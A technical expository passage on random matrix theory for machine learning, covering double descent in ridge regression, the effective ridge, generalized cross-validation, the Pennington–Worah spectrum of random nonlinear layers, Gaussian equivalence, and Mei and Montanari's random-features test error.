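In linear regression, the peak occurs where the number of parameters matches the number of samples and the penalty is far below its best value. Changing any one of these three quantities can create or remove the peak, so it is misleading to treat it as a property of model size. Nakkiran and colleagues note that reports of double descent mostly concern models with little or no regularization. They found experimentally that a tuned penalty made test error monotone in random-feature classifiers and convolutional networks.

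Their guarantee does not extend to all data distributions. They constructed a counterexample, with non-Gaussian inputs and noise whose variance depends on the input, in which more data hurts even with the best penalty. For correlated Gaussian features, they proved that more samples never hurt if the penalty is adapted to the true covariance matrix, but they only conjectured this for the ordinary ridge penalty.

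### When a larger model is better

Adding features to move along the table changes the problem as well as the model, because the true β gets more coefficients while its length stays the same. To compare models of different sizes on the same problem, Hastie and colleagues let the labels depend on further inputs that the model omits. Let c be the fraction of r² from the p included inputs. If all the inputs are independent, the omitted ones act as extra noise. The earlier formulas then hold with r² replaced by r²c and σ² by σ² + r²(1 − c), plus a constant r²(1 − c) for the part of the signal that the model cannot represent.

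Adding features now has a benefit because it increases c. Hastie and colleagues take 1 − c = (1 + γ)⁻ᵃ and vary the exponent a. For a = 1.5, r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the unpenalized error below the threshold is at least about 4.92, barely better than predicting zero. Above the threshold it falls to about 4.33, near γ = 3.5. The global minimum is now past the interpolation threshold, as practitioners see with neural networks, although the error rises again at still larger γ.

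The best ridge penalty does better than either, with an error of about 3.68 near γ = 1, where the unpenalized error is infinite. Hastie and colleagues point out that the number of features should therefore be close to the number of samples when the penalty is tuned, but far from it when there is no penalty.

This seems to conflict with another theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues, that tuned ridge regression never gets worse as the model grows, but the models differ. Theirs use random projections of a fixed set of inputs, so every added feature brings, on average, an equal share of the signal. In the example of Hastie and colleagues, later features bring less and less signal, while the ridge penalty applies equally to all features. Whether a larger tuned model is better depends on how much signal its extra features add.

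### Correlated features and the effective ridge

Features in real data are correlated, and then the answer depends on how β lines up with the eigenvectors of Σ. The deterministic equivalent of the resolvent already covers this case. The enlarged penalty in it, κ = λ(1 + δ), is called the effective ridge. In terms of κ, the matrix λQ has the equivalent κ(Σ + κI)⁻¹, and the equation for δ becomes

κ = λ + (κ/n) tr[Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹].

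On average, the fit recovers a fraction s/(s + κ) of the coefficient along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue s. It learns directions with s much larger than κ and misses those with s much smaller.

For the variance, note that MQ² = Q − λQ², which is the derivative of λQ with respect to λ. The variance is therefore σ²/n times the derivative of tr[κΣ(Σ + κI)⁻¹] with respect to λ. Differentiating κs/(s + κ) with respect to κ gives s²/(s + κ)², so it helps to define

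g = (1/n) tr[Σ²(Σ + κI)⁻²].

By the chain rule, the variance is σ²g · dκ/dλ. Differentiating the equation for κ gives dλ/dκ = 1 − g, so the variance is σ²g/(1 − g).

The bias is harder because it contains QΣQ, which is not a derivative of Q. Removing one sample at a time solves this. The matrix QMQ is the average of Qxxᵀ Q over the samples x, and Qx ≈ Q₋x/(1 + δ) as before, where Q₋ is the resolvent without x. Since x is independent of Q₋, the matrix xxᵀ averages to Σ, and

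QMQ ≈ QΣQ/(1 + δ)² = (λ/κ)² QΣQ.

QMQ is again the derivative of λQ, so its equivalent is Σ(Σ + κI)⁻²/(1 − g). Combining the two results, with sₖ for the eigenvalues of Σ and bₖ for the component of β along the k-th eigenvector,

excess test error = [κ² Σₖ sₖbₖ²/(sₖ + κ)² + σ²g] / (1 − g).

Here Σₖ denotes a sum over k. Atanasov and colleagues derive the same formula with free probability, a theory of products and sums of large random matrices.

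In the earlier example, half of the inputs have variance 4 and half have variance 0.25, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, which gives κ ≈ 0.164. If σ² = 1, the variance term is 0.47 for every β. If r² = 5 and β lies along a high-variance input, the bias term is 0.046, or 0.2 percent of the label variance due to β. If β lies along a low-variance input instead, the bias term is 0.29, or 23 percent of that variance.

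For uncorrelated features, the equation for κ is quadratic, with the solution

κ = ½[λ + γ − 1 + √((λ + γ − 1)² + 4λ)].

Atanasov and colleagues print a version with 4γλ under the root, which does not solve their own equation, but both versions have the same limit as λ → 0, with κ = 0 below the threshold and κ = γ − 1 above it. Past the threshold, the shortest solution therefore behaves as if it had a positive penalty even though λ = 0. The peak in the formula occurs where g approaches 1. Without a penalty, g equals γ below the threshold, and above it the growing κ reduces g to 1/γ.

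The effective ridge also explains a case in which the largest model is best. In the latent-space model of Hastie and colleagues, the labels depend on d hidden variables, and each of the p features is a noisy measurement of a combination of them. Adding features averages out the measurement noise. The covariance matrix has d large eigenvalues, and β lies entirely in the span of their eigenvectors.

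With d = 20, n = 400, hidden coefficients of total length 1 and no label noise except the part of the label that the features don't determine, the formula gives a ridgeless test error of 0.18 for 200 features, 0.051 for 800 and 0.008 for 4,000. Beyond the peak, the error keeps falling and is lowest in the limit γ → ∞.

When the number of features is large, the best penalty in this model is λ → 0, even if the labels are noisy. The measurement noise in the features adds something close to a multiple of the identity to XXᵀ, just as a ridge penalty would. With 4,000 features, κ is about 9.4 at λ = 0, while the large eigenvalues are about 201, so the fit keeps nearly all of the signal and suppresses the noise directions. The peak at the threshold remains when λ = 0, and a suitable penalty removes it here too.

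### Estimating test error from training error

Removing a single sample also connects the test error to the training error. The prediction error on sample i after training on all the data equals the error that the model would make on it after training without it, divided by 1 + xᵢᵀQ₋xᵢ/n. This divisor is close to 1 + δ = κ/λ for every sample. Squaring and averaging gives

training error ≈ (λ/κ)² × test error,

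where the test error includes σ². In the table's example with γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, κ is 0.174. The test error is 1.74 and the training error is 0.57, about a third as large.

The data alone determine the ratio, because κ ≈ n/tr[(XXᵀ/n + λI)⁻¹]. Dividing the training error by the estimated (λ/κ)² therefore estimates the test error without held-out data and without knowledge of Σ, β or σ². Statisticians introduced this estimate in the late 1970s as generalized cross-validation (GCV), an approximation to training n times with one sample left out each time. In its usual form it is

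GCV(λ) = training error / (1 − tr(MQ)/n)².

When p > n and λ = 0, the training error and the denominator are both zero, but the factors of λ cancel if both are written in terms of XXᵀ. Hastie and colleagues give the corresponding formula for leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates the test error of a model that fits its training data perfectly by averaging ([(XXᵀ)⁻¹y]ᵢ / [(XXᵀ)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ)² over the samples. They also prove that, for uncorrelated features, choosing λ by leave-one-out or generalized cross-validation gives the same limiting error as the best λ. A practitioner can therefore avoid the peak without knowing r² or σ².

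### How accurate the formulas are at finite size

The derivations so far concern a limit, but real data sets are finite. For Gaussian features, the exact average variance is σ²p/(n − p − 1) below the threshold. With n = 200 and p = 180 this is 9.47σ², while the limiting formula gives 9σ². The gap widens near p = n, where a few eigenvalues control the result. Hastie and colleagues also used n = 200 to compare simulated errors with their limiting curves for the uncorrelated and omitted-input models. Atanasov and colleagues simulated uncorrelated features with λ = 0.001, averaged over 20 training sets, and found excellent agreement with theory for the test error, the training error and the GCV estimate.

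Hastie and colleagues proved that the ridge formulas for correlated features are accurate to nearly order 1/√n, the size of ordinary statistical fluctuations. Their proof assumes that every moment of the entries is bounded and that p/n stays away from 1. For the shortest solution, they proved only a weaker error bound, of order n^(−1/7).

Stark and Dörnemann (2026), in *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices*, removed several of these conditions. They need only bounded fourth moments, and p/n may equal 1. The true excess error differs from the formula by at most order ‖β‖²/√n + σ²/n, uniformly over a fixed range of penalties. They also bound the error of GCV by order 1/√n, and the penalty it selects adds at most that much test error. The range of penalties must exclude zero, so the results do not cover the unpenalized peak.

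Stark and Dörnemann also found a gap in the literature. Many papers in this field rely on a 2011 theorem by Rubio and Mestre, and Hastie and colleagues use it in one of their proofs of the ridgeless formula. The theorem's proof uses a lemma that the average deviation of n quadratic forms from their expected values goes to zero when each form's matrix is independent of its own sample.

Stark and Dörnemann's counterexample uses samples made of coin flips and chooses the matrices so that all n deviations equal the same random sign, which makes their average always 1 or −1. This cannot happen with resolvents, because removing one more sample barely changes them. Stark and Dörnemann use this stability to give an independent proof for sample covariance matrices. They stress that the gap does not make the published results false.

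Han and Xu (2026), in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators*, describe the whole distribution of β̂ when p > n, including the case λ = 0. The estimate β̂ behaves like a ridge estimate with penalty κ in a simpler problem, where one observes Σ^(1/2)β directly with added Gaussian noise. At λ = 0, κ solves tr[Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹] = n.

This gives error measures other than squared error, which depend on more than the spectrum of X. It also shows that, for most β, the penalty chosen by GCV is close to the best for estimating β and yields the shortest valid confidence intervals for its coefficients. GCV targets prediction error, so its design gives no reason to expect either result.

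*A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) covers kernel regression, where there can be infinitely many features and they can be nonlinear in the inputs. The paper bounds the relative error of the formulas, so they remain informative when the test error is close to zero. The formulas also agree closely with the paper's experiments for small n and for learning curves with several descents. However, the assumptions about the features are hard to verify in practice, and the formula requires the exact eigenvalues and eigenfunctions of the kernel. GCV can be computed without them, and the paper proves a finite-sample guarantee for it under the same assumptions.

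## Adding a nonlinearity: Pennington and Worah's spectrum of a random layer

The errors of linear regression on the inputs depend on the spectrum of XᵀX/n. A random-features model runs linear regression on F = f(XWᵀ/√d), the output of a layer with N random features, so its errors depend on the spectrum of FᵀF/n. The Marchenko–Pastur law does not give this spectrum, because it assumes independent entries and the entries of F depend on one another. Pennington and Worah found a formula for this spectrum in 2017.

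### Why the entries are dependent

The entry of F for sample i and feature a is f(xᵢ·wₐ/√d), where xᵢ is the sample and wₐ is the feature's weight vector. If the entries of X and W are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the argument of f is approximately standard normal when d is large. However, all entries in a row share xᵢ, and all entries in a column share wₐ. The derivation of the Marchenko–Pastur law removed one column and used its independence from the others. Here every column depends on X, so the columns are not independent.

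This dependence leaves any two entries nearly uncorrelated. Suppose f(z) has mean zero for a standard normal z, and take two samples i and j with overlap ρ = xᵢ·xⱼ/d. For small ρ, the average of f(xᵢ·w/√d) f(xⱼ·w/√d) over a weight vector w is ζρ plus terms of order ρ² and higher, where ζ is the square of the average of f′(z). The overlap is typically of size 1/√d and equally likely to be positive or negative, so this average is close to zero when d is large.

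If we also take two features, we select four entries at the corners of a rectangle in F. The two weight vectors are independent, so the average product of the four entries is the average of (ζρ)², or ζ²/d. This also goes to zero as d grows, but the average of s² over the eigenvalues s of FᵀF/n is a sum over about N²n² such rectangles, divided by Nn². The rectangles therefore contribute ζ²N/d, which does not vanish in the proportional limit. A matrix with independent entries of mean zero has no such term.

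### The theorem

Pennington and Worah computed the limiting spectrum for Gaussian X and W. The activation function matters only through two averages over a standard normal z:

η = E[f(z)²] and ζ = (E[f′(z)])².

Integration by parts turns E[f′(z)] into E[z f(z)], which is the slope of the line that best fits f(z). So η is the variance of f(z), ζ is the part of that variance the line explains, and ζ/η is the linear fraction, which equals 1 only if f is linear.

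The centred ReLU is f(z) = max(z, 0) − 1/√(2π). The average of max(z, 0)² is 1/2, and subtracting the squared mean gives η = 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. The slope is 1 or 0 with equal probability, so ζ = (1/2)² = 0.25 and ζ/η ≈ 0.733.

| Activation f(z) | η | ζ | ζ/η |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh z | 0.394 | 0.367 | 0.930 |
| centred ReLU | 0.341 | 0.25 | 0.733 |
| z³ | 15 | 9 | 0.6 |
| centred absolute value | 0.363 | 0 | 0 |
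| z³ − 3z | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Without centring, the ReLU's mean of 0.399 adds the same constant to every entry of F. This creates one large eigenvalue, about 0.159N, and leaves the bulk of the spectrum unchanged.

The proof again uses the moment method, with each step of a closed walk between features and samples now contributing an entry of F. The trees that survive the limit for independent entries still contribute, but so do walks that go round a loop of distinct links, such as the rectangle, which has four. The product of entries around a loop of 2l links averages ζˡ/dˡ⁻¹, and there are enough loops that their total contribution does not vanish in the limit.

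The surviving walks trace out loops joined to one another at single points, with every link in exactly one loop. A link that the walk crosses out and back counts as a loop of two and contributes η. Benigni and Péché (2021), in *Eigenvalue distribution of some nonlinear models of random matrices*, count the same figures and describe them as trees of cycles, or cactus graphs. For s² there are three of them. Two are trees, which contribute η² and η²N/n as they would for independent entries, and the third is the rectangle:

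average of s² = η²(1 + N/n) + ζ²N/d.

Pennington and Worah sum all the figures with a generating function, a power series whose coefficients are the contributions to each moment. Their result is an equation for the Stieltjes transform m(z) of FᵀF/n. With T = 1 − (N/n)(1 + zm), it reads

1 + zm = mT [η − (N/d)ζ(1 + zm) + (N/d)ζ(η − ζ)mT].

Multiplying this out produces a quartic equation in m, and its solution gives the eigenvalue density in the same way as for the Marchenko–Pastur law.

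The equation simplifies at both ends of the range of ζ. If ζ = η, the activation is linear, the last term in the bracket vanishes, and the equation becomes a cubic. This is the known equation for a product of two independent Gaussian matrices, since F is then proportional to XWᵀ. If ζ = 0, the equation reduces to 1 + zm = ηmT. For η = 1 this is the Marchenko–Pastur equation with ratio N/n, so the layer's output has the same limiting spectrum as a matrix with independent entries. When n = N = d and η = 1, the upper edge of the bulk is 4 for ζ = 0 and 6.75 for a linear activation.

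Pennington and Worah checked the theorem on a family of piecewise linear activations running from the identity through the ReLU to the absolute value. The distance between the simulated and predicted spectra went to zero as the width grew for every activation.

### Memorizing random labels

In their first application, the labels are random numbers, independent of the inputs. The training error after a ridge fit measures how well the model can memorize them.

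With features F, the training residuals are λ(FFᵀ/n + λI)⁻¹y. For labels of variance 1, the training error is the average of λ²/(s + λ)² over the n eigenvalues s of FFᵀ/n, which is λ² times the derivative of the Stieltjes transform of FFᵀ/n at z = −λ. The matrices FFᵀ/n and FᵀF/n have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so the quartic gives the training error once we account for the extra zero eigenvalues. The error depends only on the ratios λ/η and ζ/η, because multiplying λ, η and ζ by the same constant leaves it unchanged.

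As λ → 0, only the zero eigenvalues contribute, and the training error tends to

[1 − N/n]₊,

meaning 1 − N/n or zero, whichever is larger. With N features the model can reproduce N of the n independent components of the labels, and with N ≥ n it reproduces them all. A linear activation is the exception when N > d, because the features are then combinations of only d inputs. The error in that case is [1 − d/n]₊, however many features the layer has.

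The quartic shows how much the nonlinearity lowers the training error at a positive penalty. For n = N = 2d, η = 1 and λ = 0.1, the training error is 0.52 with a linear activation, 0.23 with a rescaled ReLU and 0.16 with an activation that has ζ = 0. The average of s is η in all three cases, but a smaller ζ leaves fewer eigenvalues near s = 0, where λ²/(s + λ)² is largest.

To test whether any other detail of f matters, Pennington and Worah drew a new random fifth-degree polynomial as the activation for every simulated point, fixing only the ratio η/ζ. The points fell on the theoretical curves over many orders of magnitude of λ. They concluded that functions with small ζ might have more expressive power. That is right for memorization, but a model that fits random labels more easily does not necessarily predict better on new data, and we cannot tell whether it does from the training error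 on this task.

### A linear layer plus noise

The quartic does not make it obvious why two numbers are enough. Péché (2019), in *A note on the Pennington-Worah distribution*, identified the same spectrum in a much simpler matrix,

√ζ · XWᵀ/√d + √(η − ζ) · Z,

where Z is an n × N matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries. The layer behaves like a linear layer whose outputs have been mixed with fresh noise, although f is deterministic and nobody added any noise. This is Gaussian equivalence.

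A short calculation shows where the noise comes from. Fix the data X. Each column of F belongs to one weight vector, so the columns are independent draws from the same distribution, and their covariance matrix K has n rows and n columns. The diagonal entries of K are about η. The entry for samples i and j is ζρ plus terms of order ρ², by the same expansion as before. Those extra terms are of size 1/d, so the sum of their squares over all n² entries stays bounded as n grows. A perturbation that small cannot shift more than a vanishing fraction of the n eigenvalues by any fixed amount. Apart from a few possible outliers, then, K has the spectrum of

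ζXXᵀ/d + (η − ζ)I.

The columns of Péché's matrix have exactly this covariance. The bulk spectrum of a sample covariance matrix depends almost entirely on the covariance, so the two matrices have the same bulk spectrum.

This argument also explains why the equation has degree four. The eigenvalues of XXᵀ/d follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, whose equation is quadratic. Turning each eigenvalue s into ζs + η − ζ gives the spectrum of K. The layer has only N features, which act as samples from a distribution with covariance K, and this sampling adds a second quadratic equation.

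For the centred ReLU, the eigenvalues of K are 0.25s + 0.091. If n = 2d, half of the s are zero, but every eigenvalue of K is at least 0.091. The nonlinear part therefore lets a wide layer fit labels that no linear function of the inputs could fit, which is why the linear activation was an exception in the memorization task.

Many papers write the equivalence with constants μ₀, μ₁ and μ⋆ in place of η and ζ. Here μ₀ is the mean of f(z), μ₁ is the slope E[z f(z)], and μ⋆ is the standard deviation of what remains after subtracting the constant and linear parts. For a centred activation, μ₁² = ζ and μ⋆² = η − ζ. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses this form to study models that generate data by learning to remove noise. It begins by replacing the nonlinear feature matrix with the linear one.

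### Proofs and extensions

The original derivation was incomplete. A referee for the 2017 conference noticed that the supplement to Pennington and Worah's paper listed as a lemma a formula whose proof was described there as "still lacking". Several groups have since proved the result or a closely related one, using different methods and covering different kinds of data and weights.

Louart, Liao and Couillet (2017), in *A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks*, worked at the same time as Pennington and Worah but kept the data matrix fixed, with only the weights random. They require f to be Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded, as the ReLU's is. Their spectrum is that of an ordinary sample covariance matrix with true covariance K. The formula assumes no distribution for the inputs, so it applies directly to real data. But one has to compute K for each dataset, and Benigni and Péché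 point out that K depends on more than the mean and variance of the weights. For example, if a fixed input has only a few large entries, the weighted sum need not be close to Gaussian.

Benigni and Péché proved that the quartic also holds for non-Gaussian data and weights. Their proof assumes that the distributions of the data and weights have tails that decay faster than exponentially, and that the activation is real analytic, which roughly means that it equals its own Taylor series near every point. The sigmoid, tanh and softplus meet this condition, but the ReLU does not, although their simulations include it. They first treat polynomials, where the graphs can be counted directly, and then approximate other functions by polynomials.

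Piccolo and Schröder (2021), in *Analysis of one-hidden-layer Neural Networks via the Resolvent Method*, reached the same equation with much less counting. They treat F as a matrix with correlated entries and derive the equation for its resolvent directly. The relevant correlations correspond to the loops in the moment method. They acknowledge that this approach has no great advantage without biases, but it helps when each feature has a random bias, a constant b that the network adds to the weighted sum before applying f. Real networks usually have biases. With biases, the equation keeps its form, but averages that involve the bias replace η and ζ, and there is one outlier eigenvalue of order N.

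A feature with bias b applies f(z + b), so different features in a layer with random biases use different activations. *A Random Matrix Perspective on Mixtures of Nonlinearities in High Dimensions* (Adlam, Levinson and Pennington, 2021) takes this view and solves the model for any mixture of activations. If the samples are nearly orthogonal and of nearly equal length, the equations depend on the inputs only through their eigenvalue distribution. The predicted spectra matched simulations for the airplane images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, and for two digits of MNIST, after subtracting the mean.

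Adlam and colleagues also found that a mixture of activations can beat the best single one. In one experiment with d = 192 and n = N = 384, they measured training error on labels that were a random linear function of the inputs plus noise. Some features were purely linear (ζ = η) and the rest had ζ = 0. The result makes sense given the equivalence, since a single activation gives every feature the same proportions of signal and noise. A mixture supplies clean linear features for the signal and nonlinear ones for fitting what is left, and the regression can weight the two groups separately. Adlam and colleagues also report lower test error with a mixture when the labels come from a linear rule.

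### The conjecture about deep networks

Pennington and Worah were most interested in the case ζ = 0. In this case, if the layer is as wide as the input (N = d) and η = 1, then FᵀF/n and XᵀX/n have the same limiting spectrum. They conjectured that the spectrum stays the same through any number of such layers, each with fresh random weights.

Pennington and Worah tested this on ten-layer networks by comparing the spectrum after the tenth layer with the prediction for the first. As the width grew, the distance between the two kept shrinking for the centred absolute value, which has ζ = 0, but levelled off at a positive value for the other activations. For the rescaled ReLU, with ζ = 0.733, depth distorts the spectrum however wide the network is, though they note that a small nonzero ζ may do little harm.

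Pennington and Worah hoped that an activation with ζ near 0 might speed up training, at least early on, because it would preserve the whole distribution of eigenvalues from layer to layer. Batch normalization, a popular technique that rescales each feature during training, keeps the average eigenvalue constant but does not control the rest of the distribution. They left testing this idea to future work, and another referee was unsure how applicable the results would be to deep learning in practice.

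Benigni and Péché proved the conjecture for bounded analytic activations and any fixed number of layers. Their proof does not cover the absolute value, which is neither bounded nor analytic. They describe the model as a toy because the proof relies on the weight matrices being independent, and they would no longer be independent after training.

Later results make the property look less useful. Piccolo and Schröder showed that it disappears once the features have random biases. The relevant ζ is then, up to a scale factor, the average of (E[f′(z + b)])² over the biases b. It can be zero only if the average slope is zero for almost every b, which forces f to be constant. In their simulations with the absolute value, the spectra of the deeper layers converged to the prediction when there were no biases, but not when there were.

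Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel for Linear-Width Neural Networks*, followed the spectrum through several layers for activations with two bounded derivatives, normalized so that η = 1. Like Adlam and colleagues, they need only nearly orthogonal samples, so the inputs can be correlated. Their rule repeats the two steps of the one-layer calculation at each layer. Each eigenvalue s of the previous layer's n × n Gram matrix becomes ζs + 1 − ζ, and the finite width of the new layer then spreads these values out as in the Marchenko–Pastur law. The predicted spectra agreed with those of random networks on CIFAR-10 images.

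When ζ = 0, the first step sends every eigenvalue to 1, so the output follows the Marchenko–Pastur law for any input spectrum. The layer therefore replaces the spectrum of its input with that of pure noise, and Pennington and Worah saw no change because their inputs were already pure noise. Gaussian equivalence is consistent with this, since at ζ = 0 the linear term vanishes and F looks like a noise matrix unrelated to X. This is undesirable in a layer that has to pass information on, and it weakens the best argument for the hoped-for speed-up in training. None of these theorems is about training speed, so the speed-up remains a hypothesis.

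### Work since 2024

Recent papers have mostly studied how far the linear-plus-noise picture extends. Dabo and Male (2024), in *A traffic approach for profiled Pennington-Worah matrices*, let the variances of the weights and data differ from entry to entry. The picture still holds for odd polynomial activations, but the strengths of the linear part and the noise also vary from entry to entry.

Dabo and Male also say more about the noise. Any activation is a sum of Hermite polynomials (z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on), which are uncorrelated with one another when z is standard normal. The first one gives the linear part, and each higher one turns into its own independent Gaussian matrix. It follows that two activations applied to the same XWᵀ produce independent noise if they share no Hermite polynomial above the first, and correlated noise otherwise. (Where they restate Péché's result, the noise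 term has the wrong scaling. It should contain 1/√n, and they print 1/√d.)

*Genus expansion for non-linear random matrix ensembles with applications to neural networks* (Muça Cirone, Hamdan and Salvi, 2024) extended the graph-counting approach to deep networks with polynomial activations and sparse or non-Gaussian weights. Its theorems cover the input-output Jacobian and the neural tangent kernel, but not FᵀF.

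Heavy-tailed weights, which are occasionally enormous, change the limiting spectrum. Guionnet and Piccolo (2025), in *Global law of conjugate kernel random matrices with heavy-tailed weights*, studied weights that may not have a finite variance, and very sparse weights with only a few nonzero entries per row. A single large weight can then dominate the sum xᵢ·wₐ, and features that put large weights on the same input become strongly correlated. For bounded, odd and smooth activations the spectrum still converges, but the limit depends on the whole weight distribution and on more properties of f than η and ζ. They chose this setting because trained networks often have strongly correlated weights, which independent Gaussian entries describe poorly.

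The linear equivalent can also fail when the data are structured. Cranston, Kemp and colleagues (2026), in *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data*, studied four clusters of points in which opposite clusters share a label, so no linear rule can separate the classes. They added to the equivalent matrix a quadratic term, which captures outlier eigenvalues whose eigenvectors carry the labels. With random weights, a fixed signal strength and n proportional to d, no such outliers appear, and the linear equivalent omits nothing useful.

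Kanazawa (2026), in *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features*, proved the spectral result for networks whose weights and inputs are complex numbers. In these networks f(h) can have linear components in both h and its complex conjugate, so the equivalent matrix has two linear terms plus noise.

Kanazawa also warns that "Gaussian equivalence" can refer in the literature to the spectrum, to the training and test errors, or to the joint distribution of a few projections of the features. Proving one does not prove the others. For example, the spectrum of FᵀF/n determines the training error on random labels but not the test error, which also depends on the eigenvectors. Kanazawa credits Hu and Lu (2023) with a general theorem that, for a broad class of convex training losses, nonlinear random features give the same training and test errors as Gaussian features with the same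 covariance.

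## The double-descent curve of a network with random first-layer weights

In linear regression, p is both the number of parameters and the number of inputs, so adding parameters changes the problem being learned. In a random-features model, the number of samples n, the input dimension d and the number of features N can vary separately, so we can fix the data and widen the network. *The generalization error of random features regression* (Mei and Montanari, 2020) gives the exact test error of this model in the proportional limit.

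### The model and the theorem

The samples are random points on a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions, and so are the first-layer weight vectors. Each label is the sum of a linear function β₀ + β·x, a random nonlinear function of x with variance v, and noise of variance σ². The model fits output weights a to the features F = f(XWᵀ/√d) by minimizing

(1/n)‖y − Fa‖² + (N/d)λ‖a‖².

The factor N/d keeps the penalty comparable across widths, because spreading the same function over more features makes ‖a‖² smaller.

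For any fixed λ > 0, the excess test error converges to

r²B + (σ² + v)V + v,

where r² = ‖β‖². The numbers B and V depend only on N/d, n/d, λ and the activation function's constants μ₁ (for its linear part) and μ⋆ (for the rest), which are 0.5 and about 0.30 for the ReLU.

The nonlinear part of the target enters the formula as noise does, and it also adds a constant v that no width or penalty can remove. In this limit the network learns only the linear part of the target, even though its features are nonlinear. Mei and Montanari tested this with n = 300 and d = 100 on three targets: x₁ with noise of variance 0.5, and two noiseless targets that added a quadratic term of variance 0.5 to x₁. The three error curves nearly coincided. The theorem covers random nonlinear functions, not fixed quadratic terms like these, so the evidence for them is experimental.

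The printed formulas for B and V are ratios of fifth-degree polynomials. (They need the ratio μ₁/μ⋆, although the paper's first statement of the theorem gives its square.) They become much simpler in terms of the effective ridge κ. As in linear regression with uncorrelated inputs, the fit recovers on average a fraction 1/(1 + κ) of β. Here κ solves

(1 − Sd/N)(1 − Sd/n) = λ/(μ₁²κ), with S = 1/(1 + κ) + μ⋆²/(μ₁²κ),

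where S must be smaller than both N/d and n/d. The equation treats N and n symmetrically, so having few features limits the fit in the same way as having few samples.

As λ → 0, the equation reduces to S = min(N, n)/d. Let U = r²κ/(1 + κ) + σ² + v. The full test error, including σ², is then

- U·n/(n − N) for N < n,
- T∞ + U·n/(N − n) for N > n,

where T∞ is the test error of an infinitely wide network.

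### How the proof works

If we substitute the ridge solution into the test error and average over the noise and the direction of β, three traces remain. Each contains the resolvent of FᵀF, and two contain it twice, multiplied by matrices such as WWᵀ and XXᵀ. The traces therefore depend on the eigenvectors of FᵀF as well as its eigenvalues, so the spectrum that Pennington and Worah found is not enough to calculate them. Hastie and colleagues had calculated the variance as λ → 0 with a simpler matrix, but without a target function.

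Mei and Montanari build a square matrix A with N + n rows, whose diagonal blocks are zero and whose off-diagonal blocks are F/√d and Fᵀ/√d. They then add multiples of I and WWᵀ/d to one diagonal block, multiples of I and XXᵀ/d to the other, and a multiple of the linear part of F to the off-diagonal blocks.

If a matrix A contains a term sC, the derivative of log det(A − ξI) with respect to s is tr[(A − ξI)⁻¹C], where ξ is a complex number. Differentiating again, with respect to the multiplier of another matrix in A, gives a trace that contains the resolvent (A − ξI)⁻¹ twice. All three traces are therefore derivatives of the same log-determinant, evaluated where the multipliers are zero.

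They still have to find that function. Its derivative with respect to ξ is minus the trace of the resolvent of A, so they calculate the trace and integrate. As in the derivation of the Marchenko–Pastur law, they remove one row and column at a time. To handle the dependence between features, they split each sample and each remaining weight vector into a part along the removed weight vector and a part perpendicular to it. The parallel parts account for nearly all the dependence and change the rest of the matrix only by a low-rank term, which they can calculate explicitly.

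The result is two coupled equations, one for each diagonal block of the resolvent, which combine into the equation for κ above. The proof also implies Gaussian equivalence for the test error.

### A peak without label noise

The table evaluates the limiting formulas for ReLU features, n = 3d, r² = 1 and a linear target, as λ → 0.

| N/n | κ/(1 + κ) | Excess error, σ² = 0 | Excess error, σ² = 0.2 |
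|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 1.63 | 3.43 |
| 1 | 0.14 | infinite | infinite |
| 1.1 | 0.14 | 1.48 | 3.54 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.13 |
| infinite | 0.14 | 0.028 | 0.092 |

In the noiseless column, the error falls, rises to a peak at N = n, and falls again. Both the bias and the variance diverge at this threshold, whereas in linear regression only the variance did.

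The formula for N < n shows why. Even with unlimited samples, the best combination of N random features would leave an error of U, because the features cannot express the linear target exactly. The part they miss acts like label noise, and least squares multiplies the error from both by n/(n − N). Mei and Montanari stress this result because practitioners usually regard many machine-learning tasks as nearly noiseless.

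They checked the theory by simulating this same setting, with ReLU features, n/d = 3 and no noise. They used penalties of 10⁻⁸ (instead of zero, for numerical stability) and 10⁻³, and averaged 20 runs for each point at several values of d. The simulations matched the theory very closely, and the error peaked at N = n for the smaller penalty. Raising the penalty from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³ lowers the limiting error at N = n from about 150 to about 0.58, which leaves only a slight bump in the curve.

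### When the widest network is best

Mei and Montanari prove that both the bias and the variance fall steadily as N grows past the threshold, whereas in linear regression the bias rises. In the network with random first-layer weights, the target stays the same as N grows, and only the term U·n/(N − n) depends on N. In every case they plotted, with or without a penalty, the lowest error occurred in the limit N/d → ∞.

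A wide random-features network does better than narrower networks of the same kind, but it is still not a good way to learn a linear function. In the noiseless example with n = 3d, ordinary least squares on the d raw inputs recovers β exactly, while the infinitely wide network has an error of 0.028.

The comparison with linear regression also explains when the penalty should be zero. As N/d → ∞, the matrix FFᵀ/N approaches μ₁²XXᵀ/d + μ⋆²I, apart from a constant that does not matter here. Ridge regression on the features then gives the same predictions as ridge regression on the raw inputs with penalty

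(d/n)(μ⋆²/μ₁²) + λ/μ₁².

This is positive even when λ = 0. The nonlinear part of the features acts as a ridge penalty, an effect Mei and Montanari call self-induced regularization.

By the linear regression result, the best penalty on the raw inputs is (d/n)(σ² + v)/r², with the nonlinear part of the target counted as noise. The self-induced penalty equals this when the signal-to-noise ratio ρ = r²/(σ² + v) is μ₁²/μ⋆², which is about 2.75 for the ReLU. When ρ is larger, the self-induced penalty is already too large, so the best λ is zero. When ρ is smaller, the best λ is (d/n)(μ₁²/ρ − μ⋆²). For the ReLU with n/d = 10, for example, the best λ is zero at ρ = 5 and about 0.24 at ρ = 0.1.

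So when the labels are clean enough, the best random-features model is enormously wide and has almost no explicit penalty, and its training error is close to zero. (The two displayed conditions in the paper's proposition are printed the wrong way round. The accompanying text has them right.)

### Tuning the penalty

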